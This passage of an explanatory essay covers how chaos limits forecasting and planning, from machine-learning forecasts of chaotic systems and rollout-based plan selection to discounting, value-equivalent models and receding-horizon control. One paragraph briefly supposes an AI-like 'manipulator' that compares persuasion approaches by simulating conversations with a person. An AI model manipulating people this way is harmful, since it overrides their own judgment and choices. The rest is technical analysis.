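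These results come from different systems and different definitions of a useful forecast, so the comparison is rough. Still, extending a forecast from 1 to 14 Lyapunov times requires an initial error about 440,000 times smaller.

Much of the early progress came from *reservoir computing*. A reservoir is a network of artificial neurons whose fixed random connections mix recent data in many nonlinear ways. Training is quick because it adjusts only the final layer, which combines the neurons' activity into a prediction. *Using Machine Learning to Replicate Chaotic Attractors and Calculate Lyapunov Exponents* (2017) applied the method to a version of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard model of an unsteady flame front. The reservoir's forecast was accurate for about 5 Lyapunov times. It then diverged from the true state but seemed to keep the right long-run statistics.

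A single reservoir scales poorly to large systems because it needs too many neurons. Pathak, Hunt and colleagues (2018), in *Model-Free Prediction of Large Spatiotemporally Chaotic Systems from Data*, ran many reservoirs in parallel, using only past observations of the system, without its equations. *Hybrid Forecasting of Chaotic Processes* (2018) combined a reservoir with an imperfect physical model.

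Later variants of reservoir computing have forecast further ahead. In *Improving the prediction of spatio-temporal chaos by combining parallel reservoir computing* (2025), one forecast of the flame equation lasted about 10 Lyapunov times, while ordinary reservoirs with up to 8,000 neurons averaged less than 5. *Kolmogorov-Arnold Reservoir Computing* (2026) raised the horizon from 2.4 to 11.9 Lyapunov times on a small version of the system, but only from about 7 to 9 on a version about nine times larger. The horizon also depends heavily on how it is defined, since the forecast that scored 2.4 still followed the main patterns for about 5 Lyapunov times.

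### Large models against built-in knowledge

Gilpin tested whether large general-purpose models forecast better than methods with built-in knowledge of dynamical systems. He simulated 135 chaotic systems, each with only a few variables, and trained 24 methods on every one. He gave each method ten typical cycles of a system, with 100 data points per cycle, and had it forecast up to 50 cycles without new data. One of the specialized methods assumes that a smooth rule determines the system's rate of change, and trains a network to find that rule. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, were among the general-purpose models and make no such assumption.

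With enough data, large general-purpose models forecast best. The best models' forecasts stayed useful for 14 Lyapunov times on average, and one of these models, NBEATS, followed the Mackey–Glass equation, a common test case, for about 22. Reservoir methods were competitive with about a hundredth of the training time, and built-in knowledge helped most when data were scarce. One reservoir method also had an accidental advantage because it uses products of pairs of variables, and the equations of most of the 135 systems consist largely of such products.

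Gilpin's definition of a useful forecast is lenient. His main measure averages the percentage error over the whole forecast so far, and a forecast counts as useful while that average stays below 50 per cent. A forecast that was perfect for 10 Lyapunov times and 100 per cent wrong from then on would count as useful until 20 Lyapunov times. A second definition, based on when the accumulated error first doubles, gave a similar average of 15 Lyapunov times.

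The data were also free of noise, which matters more. An ordinary computer stores about 16 digits, and an error in the last digit takes about 34 Lyapunov times to grow to a tenth of the system's range. Gilpin describes his results as well beyond classical horizons, but even a forecast of 22 Lyapunov times is comfortably within the limit that the logarithmic law sets for such data. With an instrument accurate to 1 per cent of the range, the error grows to a tenth of the range in 2.3 Lyapunov times, even if the forecaster knows the rules perfectly. Combining many past readings can give a better estimate of the present state than a single reading, but a hundredfold gain in precision would add only 4.6 Lyapunov times.

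Gilpin was surprised that the large models' accuracy depended only weakly on a system's Lyapunov exponent, and not at all at long range. He suggests that the models may not yet be good enough for the exponent to limit them, or that other properties of a system also affect how predictable it is. The first explanation fits the data, which are noiseless, so a better model could forecast them much more accurately.

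### Models trained on thousands of systems

All these methods learn one system at a time. More recent models train on thousands of systems and then forecast a new one from a short record, without further training. To train one such model, *Panda*, Lai, Bao and Gilpin (2025) started with 129 known chaotic systems, randomly altered their parameters, combined them in pairs so that one system drove the other, and kept the combinations that passed several tests for chaos. This gave them about 20,000 systems. For testing, they set aside 20 of the original systems and all the systems derived from them, about 9,300 in total.

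Panda has 21 million parameters, yet it forecast the unseen systems more accurately than general time-series models with up to 200 million. The variety of the training data mattered as well as the amount. When the researchers spread the same number of data points over more systems, forecasts of unseen systems improved. Panda could also forecast the flame equation and the swirling wake behind a cylinder, though it had trained only on systems with three variables.

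Panda also forecast recordings of a double pendulum, crawling worms and electronic circuits, which contain noise and other irregularities that the simulated data lacked. It beat Chronos, a rival model trained on the same simulated systems. This is good evidence that knowledge from simulations carries over to real measurements. But the comparison used forecast errors, not horizons in Lyapunov times, so it doesn't show how much of the long horizons in noiseless tests would remain with real data.

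At long range, Panda's forecasts drift towards the system's average. This is sensible for a model trained to keep its errors small, because past the predictability horizon the average is a more accurate forecast than a detailed guess. But it makes Panda a poor simulator. *Can Transformers predict system collapse in dynamical systems?* (2026) tested Panda on a simulated food chain. Panda predicted several cycles accurately, but its later forecasts could settle towards constant values, and it could not reliably predict whether the food chain would collapse.

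Other designs preserve the long-run behaviour better. Chronos tends to repeat stretches of its recent input, which keeps the statistics plausible. DynaMix, the subject of *True Zero-Shot Inference of Dynamical Systems Preserving Long-Term Statistics* (2025), combines several recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that it captures the long-term shape of the motion better than transformer-based models do. Preserving long-run behaviour does not let a model predict the detailed state past the horizon.

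### Why training for long forecasts is difficult

*Temporal horizons in forecasting* (Vilimelis Aceituno, Miller and colleagues, 2025) shows why chaos makes it difficult to improve a model's long forecasts by training it on long forecasts. The *training horizon* is how far ahead the model has to forecast during training. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how wrong its forecasts are. At each step, the training program works out which way the loss slopes and moves the parameters downhill.

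A small change in a parameter slightly shifts the model's first predicted state. Over a training horizon T, chaos amplifies that shift by about e^(λT), and the slopes of the loss grow at the same rate. The slopes are about 150 times steeper at 5 Lyapunov times and about 22,000 times steeper at 10. The loss itself stays bounded because the system's motion is bounded, so a loss curve with such steep slopes must rise and fall repeatedly. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues prove that the number of peaks and valleys between two parameter settings also grows as e^(λT). For systems that repeat the same cycle, the number grows only in proportion to T.

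A program that moves downhill can easily get stuck in such a landscape. Training on single steps gives a smoother landscape, but the settings that best predict one step may forecast poorly over many steps. The researchers tested this trade-off on four simulated systems, a detailed climate simulation, measurements of sea temperature and Amazon's share price. The best training horizon was longer than one step, and it rarely matched the forecast horizon they wanted.

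The proofs apply to models that are already fairly accurate, and assume that the system has no randomness and that the forecaster can observe its full state. The experiments partly fit the theory. The slopes grew exponentially for Lorenz's three-variable model and a double pendulum, but only linearly for a chaotic food web. In an ecological model, more computing time made longer training horizons worthwhile, while noise limited their useful length.

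Extra computing helps, but each Lyapunov time added to the training horizon makes the loss landscape about 2.7 times rougher. A forecaster who can work out the form of the equations avoids much of this difficulty. If only a few parameter values are unknown and the data are perfect, then in theory the shortest training horizon is best, because a model that gets every step exactly right also gets the long forecast right.

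An excellent one-step score can be misleading if the model's equations have the wrong form. Gross points out that a model can predict the next point on a smooth curve by extending the last few points, without learning the rules that generate the curve. Giving a model more past values lowers its one-step error, but he finds that this improves long forecasts only if the model also contains suitable nonlinear terms.

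### Drag on a cylinder

In *Turbulence Physics Governs a Scaling Law for the Machine-Learning Predictability Ceiling*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026) claim to have found a limit on prediction that no improvement in machine learning can overcome. They simulated a fluid flowing past a cylinder and trained a small neural network to predict the drag (the force pushing the cylinder downstream) from pressure readings at three points on the cylinder's surface. The network predicted the drag at a chosen future time directly, without predicting the steps in between.

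They scored the forecasts by R², which is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average drag. For a lead time t, the scores closely followed

R² = e^(−t/τ)

where τ is a constant for each flow. The unit of time is how long the fluid takes to travel one cylinder diameter. In the most turbulent flow they tested, R² was 0.887 at a lead time of one unit. By the fitted law, it would fall to about 0.55 at five units and 0.30 at ten.

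Guan and colleagues argue that the exponential has a different cause from the Lyapunov growth of small errors, which it resembles. They disturbed their simulations slightly and measured the energy of the difference between the disturbed and undisturbed flows. This energy grew exponentially until the difference saturated the smallest eddies, then grew in proportion to time as the difference spread to larger ones. This fits the square-root growth of errors that Aurell and colleagues found in turbulence, since the energy depends on the square of the error.

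A larger initial disturbance, chosen to resemble a neural network's error, skipped the exponential stage of error growth. If a forecast's squared error grows linearly from the start, R² initially falls linearly, as e^(−t/τ) does at short lead times. The theory explains this early decline but not the exponential shape at longer lead times, which is only a good fit to the data. The law failed in a much less turbulent flow, where linear error growth did not set in abruptly and skill fell slowly at first and then rapidly.

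The experiment is good evidence that turbulence shapes how forecast skill declines, but it does not establish a limit for every forecaster. The researchers tested only one small network. Adding pressure sensors helped little, though measurements throughout the fluid might contain much more information. Their simulations suggest that knowing the initial state more precisely would help, because in the most turbulent flow a tiny disturbance took nearly five units of time to reach the stage of steady growth. A forecaster that knew the flow to within an error that small, and had an equally precise model, could forecast further ahead by most of that time.

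### When the equations are slightly wrong

When a model is wrong, measuring the initial state more precisely extends the forecast horizon only up to a point. *A Monte Carlo approach to understanding the impacts of initial-condition uncertainty* (Aksoy, 2024) demonstrates this with the logistic map, rx(1 − x), where r is a fixed parameter. Aksoy varied the initial error from 10⁻³ down to 10⁻¹⁵ and measured the horizon as the number of steps until two runs differed by 0.1. Every reduction in the initial error lengthened the horizon when r was correct, but when r was slightly wrong, the horizon stopped growing once the initial error was small enough.

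For example, suppose r is close to 4 and the forecaster's estimate of r is off by a millionth. This adds an error of up to a quarter of a millionth at each step, so the horizon can't get much beyond 19 steps, however precisely the forecaster measures x. Aksoy stresses that a fixed limit of this kind can appear even in a system without eddies of different sizes. Unlike Lorenz's limit for turbulent fluids, this one keeps rising as the model improves.

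A wrong model can also make an ensemble forecast overconfident. Suppose a forecaster uses Lorenz's doubling rule, knows the starting number to within 10⁻⁹, and runs many simulations from slightly different starts. If the rule is wrong by a millionth at each step, the simulations may all be off by about 0.03 after 15 steps, yet they will still be within about 0.00003 of one another, so the forecaster would be almost certain of a false answer. Aksoy found a similar effect in his ensembles, whose relative spread shrank as the error in r grew. Varying r randomly between the simulations did not lengthen the horizon, and too much variation shortened it.

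Philosophers and statisticians Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith argue that slightly wrong equations can spoil even probability forecasts. They call the problem *structural model error* because the equations have the wrong form, which no choice of parameters can correct. In their example, a forecaster predicts a fish population with the logistic map, but the true rule contains a small extra term. The forecaster's probabilities become badly misleading, and anyone who bets on them can lose heavily.

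In the logistic map, an error of one thousandth in the parameter r can spoil even the baseline forecast by giving the wrong long-run behaviour. Most values of r between about 3.57 and 4 give chaos, but in narrow gaps the numbers settle into a repeating cycle. One such gap starts at r = 1 + √8, or about 3.8284. At 3.829 the numbers eventually repeat every three steps, while at 3.828 they never settle into a cycle.

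Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin reply that an example about fish does not show that climate projections fail in this way. A critic would have to show that the errors become serious for the projected quantities within the projection period. Aksoy gives another reason for caution, which is that the long-run statistics of many large systems seem to change smoothly when the rules change slightly, unlike those of the logistic map. He leaves open how far his own results apply to such systems, and says it is unclear whether small-scale processes in storm clouds behave this smoothly.

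Forecasters can also compare past probability forecasts with what happened. If events they called 90 per cent likely occurred only 60 per cent of the time, they can widen their ensembles or adjust the probabilities. This helps correct errors that have appeared before, but not errors that arise in conditions their records do not cover. Frigg and his colleagues therefore make a strong case against trusting an ensemble merely because its simulations agree, but a weaker one against probability forecasts in general.

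### How much of the gap skill can close

The formula that combines the two kinds of error shows how much further ahead a better model could forecast. Suppose the initial error is a thousandth of the tolerance, and the model's errors have the same effect as an initial error of a tenth of the tolerance.

| Model | Horizon in Lyapunov times |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.3 |
| Ten times more accurate | 4.5 |
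| A hundred times more accurate | 6.2 |
| Perfect | 6.9 |

A more skilled forecaster could triple the horizon here, but most of the gain would come from the first hundredfold improvement. Forecasting beyond 6.9 Lyapunov times requires a better estimate of the starting state. A skilled forecaster can improve that estimate by combining past measurements or choosing where to place the instruments, until the error reaches the noise floor.

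In noiseless simulations, model error and rounding account for nearly all of the remaining gap, so better methods have extended the horizon quickly. In a real system with imprecise instruments, the same improvement in modelling may add very little. How much a very capable forecaster could still improve predictions of a real system therefore depends on whether model error or measurement error is currently larger in that system, and a long horizon on simulated data does not show which.

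## Choosing a plan by simulating its consequences

A planner has to forecast the outcome of each course of action it might take and compare the forecasts. The simplest method is to propose candidate plans and simulate one future for each, called a *rollout*. The planner scores each rollout by how well it meets the goal, then carries out the plan whose rollout scored highest.

Lorenz's doubling rule shows that choosing a plan by simulation works well only before the prediction horizon. Suppose a planner knows the starting number to within a millionth and may nudge it once, by up to a thousandth in either direction. It wants the number to be as high as possible at a certain step, and tries 100 evenly spaced nudges in simulation. If the target is step 10, the doublings have magnified the nudges about a thousandfold, so the simulated results cover the whole interval from 0 to 1 and the best is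 about 0.99. The planner's error has grown only to about 0.001, so the real number will also be about 0.99. If the target is step 30, the best simulated result is again about 0.99, but the error has exceeded the interval since about step 20. The real number could be anywhere between 0 and 1, with an average of 0.5, so a random nudge would have worked just as well.

### Why the best-looking plan is the luckiest

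Past the horizon, a rollout's score is close to a random draw from the system's long-run distribution, so the plan with the highest score is the one with the luckiest draw. Suppose 100 equally good plans are each scored with one rollout, and the scores follow a bell curve. The best score will be, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Any one plan would score that high only about once in 165 rollouts, so the winner looks outstanding even though it is no better than the rest.

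The more plans the planner tries, the better the top-scoring one looks, even if all of them are equally good. The top scorer among 10,000 equally good plans looks about 3.9 standard deviations above average, and among a million, about 4.9. A faster computer would let this planner try more plans, which would raise its confidence in the plan it picks without improving the outcome.

Real plans usually differ at least slightly in merit. Suppose the true merits of the 100 plans have a standard deviation of 0.1, where 1 is the standard deviation of the luck in a single rollout. The best plan's true merit is then about 0.25 above average. The table shows the average result when the planner runs several rollouts of each plan and picks the plan with the highest mean score.

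| Rollouts per plan | How far above average the winner looks | How far above average it really is |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.52 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| 800 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If a planner simulates each plan once, only 1 per cent of the top-scoring plan's apparent advantage is real. A planner that understands this can lower its expectations accordingly, but will still choose the same plan.

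### What many rollouts recover

The right-hand column improves because luck averages out. As with weather ensembles, the noise in an average of n independent runs falls as 1/√n. If a planner runs each of two plans n times, the difference between their average scores has a standard error of √(2/n), measured in standard deviations of a single run. For a true difference of 0.1 to equal two standard errors,

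2√(2/n) = 0.1, so n = 800

When the difference between two plans is 0.1, a planner that runs each plan 800 times picks the better one about 98 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent if it runs each plan once. Reaching the same accuracy takes four times as many runs if the difference is half as large, and 80,000 runs per plan if it is 0.01.

The number of runs needed is large, but it grows far more slowly than the precision needed to extend a detailed forecast. Detecting a difference ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many runs, while extending the prediction horizon by 10 Lyapunov times requires measuring the starting state about 22,000 times more precisely.

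Planners commonly reduce the number of runs needed to compare two plans by testing both from the same starting states and with the same random disturbances, so that much of the chance variation cancels out. This is effective before the predictability horizon, but after it, two runs that began identically are no more alike than any other two, so little of the variation cancels.

A plan that raises the average score by 0.1 standard deviations raises the chance of an above-average result only from 50 to 54 per cent, and no number of runs will show whether the result will be above average this time. Extra runs also don't remove model error. If the simulator overstates one plan's score by 0.1 standard deviations, the planner will be confident after 800 runs in a difference that doesn't exist.

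The same arithmetic applies to the manipulator whose two approaches work 30 per cent and 5 per cent of the time. About 17 simulated conversations with each approach are enough to separate them by two standard errors, but separating 5 per cent from 4 per cent takes about 3,400 with each. These numbers assume that the simulation gets the probabilities right. AI Impacts doubts that it could, partly because a person's possible behaviours may be spread over an extremely large space, and partly because the probabilities themselves may change chaotically.

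### When an average can be trusted

Simulation is safest when a system visits its possible states with fixed frequencies, wherever it starts. Mathematicians call such a system *ergodic*. One long simulation of it gives the same averages as many short ones, and past records remain a good guide to the future. Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues assume this property in their proofs about training forecasters.

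This stability also limits what a plan can achieve. In a chaotic system of this kind, the effect of a single nudge on the averages usually dies away. The nudge in the doubling rule determines what happens at step 10 but leaves the average at step 30 unchanged, and an ensemble would correctly show all 100 nudges to be equal. To change long-run averages, the planner has to make a lasting change to the system's rules, as rising carbon dioxide does to the climate.

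Other systems have several regimes. Some shallow lakes can stay clear or murky for many years, depending on their past. Suppose fishing in a lake scores 80 when the water is clear and 20 when it is murky. One long simulation that starts clear may never enter the murky regime, and so give an average of 80. An ensemble divided equally between the two regimes gives an average of 50, a score the lake has in neither. The choice of plan may depend on how likely each plan is to tip the lake from one regime into the other, and rare changes of regime are easy to miss. If a plan has a 1 per cent chance of tipping the lake, there is a 37 per cent chance that this will not happen in any of 100 rollouts.

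Statistics can also drift. Suppose a planner estimates an average from past records, with one independent observation a month, and the true average rises by 0.1 standard deviations a year. Using more months reduces the noise but brings in older, less relevant data. The typical error is smallest with about 31 months of data, at about 0.22 standard deviations, which is more than twice the difference that 800 rollouts could detect. Fitting a trend would help if the drift were steady, but not if it changed direction unpredictably.

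### Following the slope of a simulation

Trying plans at random is slow, so many programs calculate which small changes to a plan would raise its score. They describe the plan as a *policy*, a rule that assigns an action to each situation and has adjustable numbers called parameters. They trace how a small change in each parameter would affect the score, step by step through the rollout, and then adjust the parameters to raise the score. In a chaotic system, these effects grow exponentially with the length of the rollout, as they do in training for long forecasts.

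*PIPPS* (Parmas, Rasmussen and colleagues, 2018) showed how severe the problem can be even in a small task. A program had to push a cart back and forth to swing an attached pendulum upright and keep it there. Each attempt lasted three seconds, with ten actions a second. Estimating the slope from 1,000 simulated runs worked well for some policies, but when the researchers shifted the parameters far enough in one direction, the variance of the estimate became about 400,000 times larger. They calculated that an accurate slope would then take about 400 million runs, and that a program using the estimated slope would in practice wander at random.

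Yet the average score still changed smoothly with the parameters, as two independent estimates confirmed. The information the program needed was still there, but it was almost impossible to extract from the slopes of individual runs. Parmas and colleagues therefore used a *likelihood-ratio* method, which compares the scores of runs with different random disturbances and does not need each run's slope. With a moderate amount of noise in one version of the task, it succeeded in 96 per cent of experiments, compared with 74 per cent for the slope method. With very little noise, the runs were too similar to compare, and its success rate fell to 57 per cent, compared with 69 per cent for the slope method. Combining the two methods worked better than using either alone in both conditions.

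*Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) reports the same pattern in a simulated four-legged robot called Ant. Over a few steps, the score varied smoothly with the policy's parameters, but over more steps it became jagged. Averaging over random runs made it smooth again, but the variance of the slopes still grew exponentially. When the researchers traced the score back through all 400 steps of a run, they found no useful policy, despite an extensive search for good training settings.

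They then cut the calculation into shorter stretches, which ignores any effect of an action that appears after the stretch ends. With very short stretches, the robot lunged a little way forward and stayed on its feet. Long stretches failed completely, and the robot learned to walk only with a narrow range of lengths in between. A standard method that learns from scores, without tracing slopes through the simulator, easily outperformed all these attempts, but such methods become less efficient as the number of parameters grows.

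Chaos therefore rules out one efficient way of searching for a plan, but planners can use others. *No-propagate algorithm for linear responses of random chaotic systems* (2023) presents a way to estimate how a chaotic system's averages respond to a change in its rules without tracing the effects of that change from step to step. The method must assume some noise at each step, which can introduce an error if the real system has none.

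Researchers can also make the simulation less chaotic. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (2023) limits how much a learned model can amplify small differences. This greatly reduced the variance of the slopes and produced policies at least as good as those from rival methods. However, a smoother model may leave out sensitivity that exists in the real system. Metz and colleagues raise this problem for collisions, where researchers want to simulate physics and "not a non-chaotic version of physics". Softening the collisions makes the slopes easier to use, but the best policy for soft collisions may not be the best for hard collisions.

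### Shorter plans for poorer models

An agent that learns its model from experience also has errors in that model, and they compound with each simulated step. Searching for high-scoring plans makes this worse, since some plans score well only because the model is wrong. Looking further ahead gives the planner more chances to find such plans.

A planner can choose better plans by ignoring the distant future, even when it cares what happens then. Suppose each of 100 plans has a near-term score that the planner predicts perfectly, with a standard deviation of 1, and a distant score that is pure luck, with a standard deviation of 3. If the planner picks the plan with the highest total, that plan's near-term score is on average 0.8 above the mean. If it picks by near-term score alone, the average is 2.5 above the mean, about three times as high. Including the distant score doesn't help because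 the planner can't predict it.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, analysed this effect in general decision problems. Their planner multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where γ is a number below 1 called the *discount factor*, and so looks roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. A factor of 0.99 gives a planning horizon of 100 steps, and 0.5 gives two. The problem itself has a true discount factor γ₀, which determines how much later rewards really matter, but the planner may use a smaller one. If it has seen the result of each action in each situation n times, then with probability at least 1 − p its loss compared with the best policy is no more than

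(γ₀ − γ)R/((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2R/(1 − γ)²) × √(ln(2SAN/p)/(2n))

R is the largest possible reward, S the number of situations and A the number of actions. N is the number of policies that could be best under the planner's discount factor. The first term is the loss from planning short-sightedly, which disappears when γ equals γ₀. The second is the loss from planning with a poor model. It grows as the planner looks further ahead and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. Some intermediate horizon therefore gives the lowest bound, and this horizon lengthens as the data improve.

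As N, the number of policies that could be best, grows, it becomes more likely that one looks best only because of accidents in the data. For a planner that considers only immediate rewards, N is 1 if no two actions tie. With ten situations and two actions, there are 1,024 possible policies, and N is at least 256 for a planner that looks far enough ahead.

To test the theory, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with a true discount factor of 0.99. They gave the planner between 5 and 50 short records of random behaviour. The best discount factor for planning rose with the amount of data in almost every problem, but on average it stayed below 0.65. The planner therefore did best by looking fewer than three steps ahead, even though rewards mattered for about a hundred steps. The problems were not chaotic, so the advantage of short plans does not depend on chaos,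 though chaos can add to it by making errors grow faster.

In another test, on a game about collecting rock samples, the planner had an accurate simulator but could run only a limited number of rollouts. It again scored best with an intermediate planning depth, and the best depth increased as the researchers raised the number of rollouts from 5,000 to 20,000 and then to 100,000. More computing power can justify looking further ahead, even when the rules are already known.

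Later work confirmed and extended this result. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) also found that intermediate horizons worked best, and that more data lengthened the best horizon. In *POMRL* (2022), the best horizon also lengthened with better prior knowledge of the rules. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) extended the theory to agents that cannot observe the full state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) trained agents to estimate how quickly model errors accumulate around each state, so that they could plan further ahead where the model was reliable. These agents learned considerably more efficiently than agents without this ability.

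Even with perfect knowledge of the future, looking further ahead doesn't always improve a plan. *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (2026) studies when to charge and discharge a battery to maximize profit. Looking further ahead raises profits at first, but makes no difference beyond a point the paper calls the *effective planning horizon*. If this is shorter than the prediction horizon, chaos doesn't make the plan any worse.

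### Modelling only what affects the choice

A planner also doesn't have to predict everything within its planning horizon. In the earlier example of a choice between a guaranteed maximum reward and an unpredictable world, the agent's model of that world can be completely wrong, as long as the agent never values the world above the reward. If the guaranteed reward were only moderate, the agent would need to know the average value of entering the world, but it could estimate that from many attempts without predicting what happens in any one of them.

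Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. Planning programs often judge a policy by repeating a calculation called a *Bellman update*, which estimates the value of a situation s as

the average of r + γv(s′)

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next situation and v(s′) is the current estimate of its value. Two models are *value equivalent*, for a given set of policies and value estimates, if they always give the same result in this calculation. A planner that uses only those policies and estimates can therefore use whichever model is simpler.

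This freedom shrinks as the planner needs its model to match more of the true results. In a problem with ten situations and two actions, 180 independent numbers describe how actions lead from one situation to another. If a model has to match the true results for two sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different value estimates, a bound proved by Grimm and colleagues implies that at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten value estimates, none remain free, and only the true model matches. An agent that must be ready for any goal therefore needs to model the whole world, while an agent with one fixed goal can ignore much of it.

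*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) introduced MuZero, the best-known program of this kind. MuZero learns to predict future rewards, values and its own choice of actions, but not what the board or screen will look like. It reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that training MuZero to reconstruct its observations as well made the model slightly more accurate but left its behavior much the same. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) cites earlier experiments in which value-equivalent models outperformed conventional ones of the same capacity.

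MuZero can succeed even though its model judges some plans poorly. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) trained dozens of MuZero agents on three simple tasks and compared the values their models predicted with the true ones. The predictions became less accurate as the policy under test moved further from the behaviour on which the agent had trained. MuZero avoids much of the harm from these errors because its search favours actions it has already learned to prefer, which are the ones its model predicts best. This also makes it harder for the agent to discover a better plan that is very different. The paper suggests that the model may mainly help the agent learn to judge values and actions well, and contribute less by looking ahead. It also mentions a version of MuZero that played Go well with only two or four simulations per move.

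Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, study value-aware models in environments with real randomness. They prove that a model that predicts a single next state can be enough for one step of planning if the value of that state equals the average value of the states that might occur. The predicted state itself need not occur. This supports the common practice of planning with deterministic models, although models that represent several possible outcomes performed better in some of their experiments.

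They also found a flaw in the usual way of training those more detailed models. The training penalises the model when the value of one randomly chosen prediction differs from the value of what happened. On average, this penalty includes an extra term equal to the variance of the predicted values, so the model can reduce the penalty by predicting too little variety. Estimating that variance from two or more predictions and subtracting it fixes the flaw for model training. The correction matters most for an agent meant to avoid disasters, because a model with too little variety would make bad outcomes look rarer than they are.

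Value equivalence removes the need to predict irrelevant details, but some choices depend entirely on details beyond the predictability horizon. If a relief agency had to send its only emergency hospital to one of two equally exposed towns three months before a hurricane, a good model would correctly assign both choices the same expected value, and choosing at random would work just as well.

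## Why replanning does not lengthen foresight, and what it does achieve

An agent that fixes its whole plan at the start needs a forecast as long as the plan. Most agents can instead plan a limited time ahead, carry out the first step, measure again and replan. This is *receding-horizon replanning*, which engineers call model predictive control.

### A window that moves but never widens

In each round of the loop, the agent estimates the present state by combining its latest measurement with its previous forecast. It then simulates candidate plans over a limited period, picks one and carries out only the first step. By then new data have arrived, and the next round begins. In *Online Digital Twins*, Reich (2026) sets out the mathematics of this loop for a physical process paired with a simulation that continuously takes in data from the process and sends back controls. He leaves numerical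 tests to later work.

Each measurement brings the error back down to δ, and the error then grows as fast as before. An agent that measures at time t can therefore predict as far as t + T, where T is the prediction horizon. If it measures again an hour later, it can predict an hour further, but an hour has also passed, so its forecast still reaches only T ahead.

In Heninger's pinball, an agent that can locate the ball to within an atom's width can predict about 12 bounces ahead. At launch it knows nothing useful about the 30th bounce. After ten bounces it can predict as far as the 22nd, and it can't predict the 30th until about the 18th. If quantum mechanics is the only limit, the agent can predict 21 or 22 bounces ahead, so it can predict the 30th by the eighth or ninth.

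Storing up measurements of a chaotic system improves an agent's estimate of the present state only to a limited extent, because old readings go out of date very fast. A pinball reading from one bounce ago is five times less precise as a guide to the present than a new one, and a reading from two bounces ago is 25 times less precise. Statisticians weight independent readings by the inverse square of their errors, so all the old readings together add 1/25 + 1/625 + …, or about 4 per cent, to the weight of the newest. This reduces the error by only 2 per cent. Old readings help more when errors grow little between measurements, but the improvement still levels off.

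Later measurements improve the agent's knowledge of the past. If it measures the ball's position to within an atom's width at the 12th bounce, and nothing has disturbed the ball, it can work backwards and correct its estimate of the launch. The corrected estimate is accurate to a 244-millionth of an atom's width in the direction in which errors grow. Running the calculation forwards again multiplies that error by 244 million, so the agent still knows the ball's present position only to within an atom's width.

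### Decisions that can wait

Whether the fixed window T matters depends on a decision's *lead time*, the gap between the last moment the agent can decide and the moment the effects matter. It does not depend on how far away the effects are today. Suppose the agent must decide by time D and the effects matter at time E. At time D, the agent can forecast as far as D + T. If E is later than that, the agent must decide before any measurement could let it forecast that far. If E is earlier, the agent loses nothing by knowing little today, because it can wait to decide until E is within the window.

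Suppose a couple book an outdoor wedding for a Saturday next June, in a place where 40 per cent of June days are dry. Their chance of a dry wedding is 40 per cent, and checking the forecast every morning for a year will not change it. A farmer nearby needs three consecutive dry days in June to make hay. If the month contains eight separate three-day spells, each with an independent 40 per cent chance of staying dry, there is a 98 per cent chance of at least one dry spell. The farmer can't say today when it will come, but a three-day forecast is enough to decide when to start mowing.

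Agents can often pay to delay a decision. The couple could reserve a tent that they can cancel until three days before the wedding. They still set the date a year ahead, but they can decide whether to keep the tent using a three-day rain forecast.

Acting faster can also greatly reduce the precision needed. Predicting the pinball 12 bounces ahead requires knowing its position to within the width of an atom. A player who can wait until two bounces before the one that matters needs to know the position only to within 0.8 mm.

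Many decisions fall between those that can wait and those that nobody can undo, because an agent can adjust them at a cost. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen (2021) modelled a decision-maker who keeps adjusting to a changing environment and pays for each adjustment. They found that short-range predictions can be much more valuable than long-range ones, even when adjustment is expensive, the decision-maker cares strongly about the future, and the distant future is very uncertain.

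A simple textbook model shows why. An agent tries to keep its position x close to a moving target θ. At each step it pays (x − θ)² for being off target, plus α times the square of the distance it has just moved. If it cares equally about all future steps, its best policy gives the target's predicted position k steps ahead a weight of μᵏ, relative to the target's present position. Here μ is the solution below 1 of

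αμ² − (1 + 2α)μ + α = 0

| Cost of adjustment, α | Weight of a forecast 5 steps ahead | Weight of a forecast 20 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.000000004 |
| 10 | 0.21 | 0.002 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.82 |

When the penalty for adjustment, α, is small, the agent can almost ignore anything more than a few steps away. The useful range of forecasts grows roughly with the square root of α, so the penalty must rise about a hundredfold before the agent needs to look ten times further ahead. An irreversible choice is the extreme case, where α is infinite. Chaos does little harm to the agent's plans if the forecast range it needs is shorter than T, but a lot if that range is much longer.

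### Holding a system in place

An agent that can act on the system as well as observe it can stop errors from building up. Suppose a machine has to keep the pinball bouncing along the straight line between the centres of two disks. Before each bounce, it measures the ball's distance from that line to within 0.1 mm and uses a magnet to shift the ball back. This leaves a deviation of up to 0.1 mm, which grows to at most 0.5 mm by the next bounce. Because the machine corrects the ball every time, the deviation is still no more than 0.5 mm at the 3,000th bounce, although the machine never predicts more than one bounce ahead.

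Control also moves the unpredictability from the ball's path to the machine's corrections. The machine can predict roughly where the ball will be at the 3,000th bounce, which no forecaster could do for a free ball. But it can't predict whether its 3,000th correction will be to the left or right, because that depends on measurement errors that have not occurred yet.

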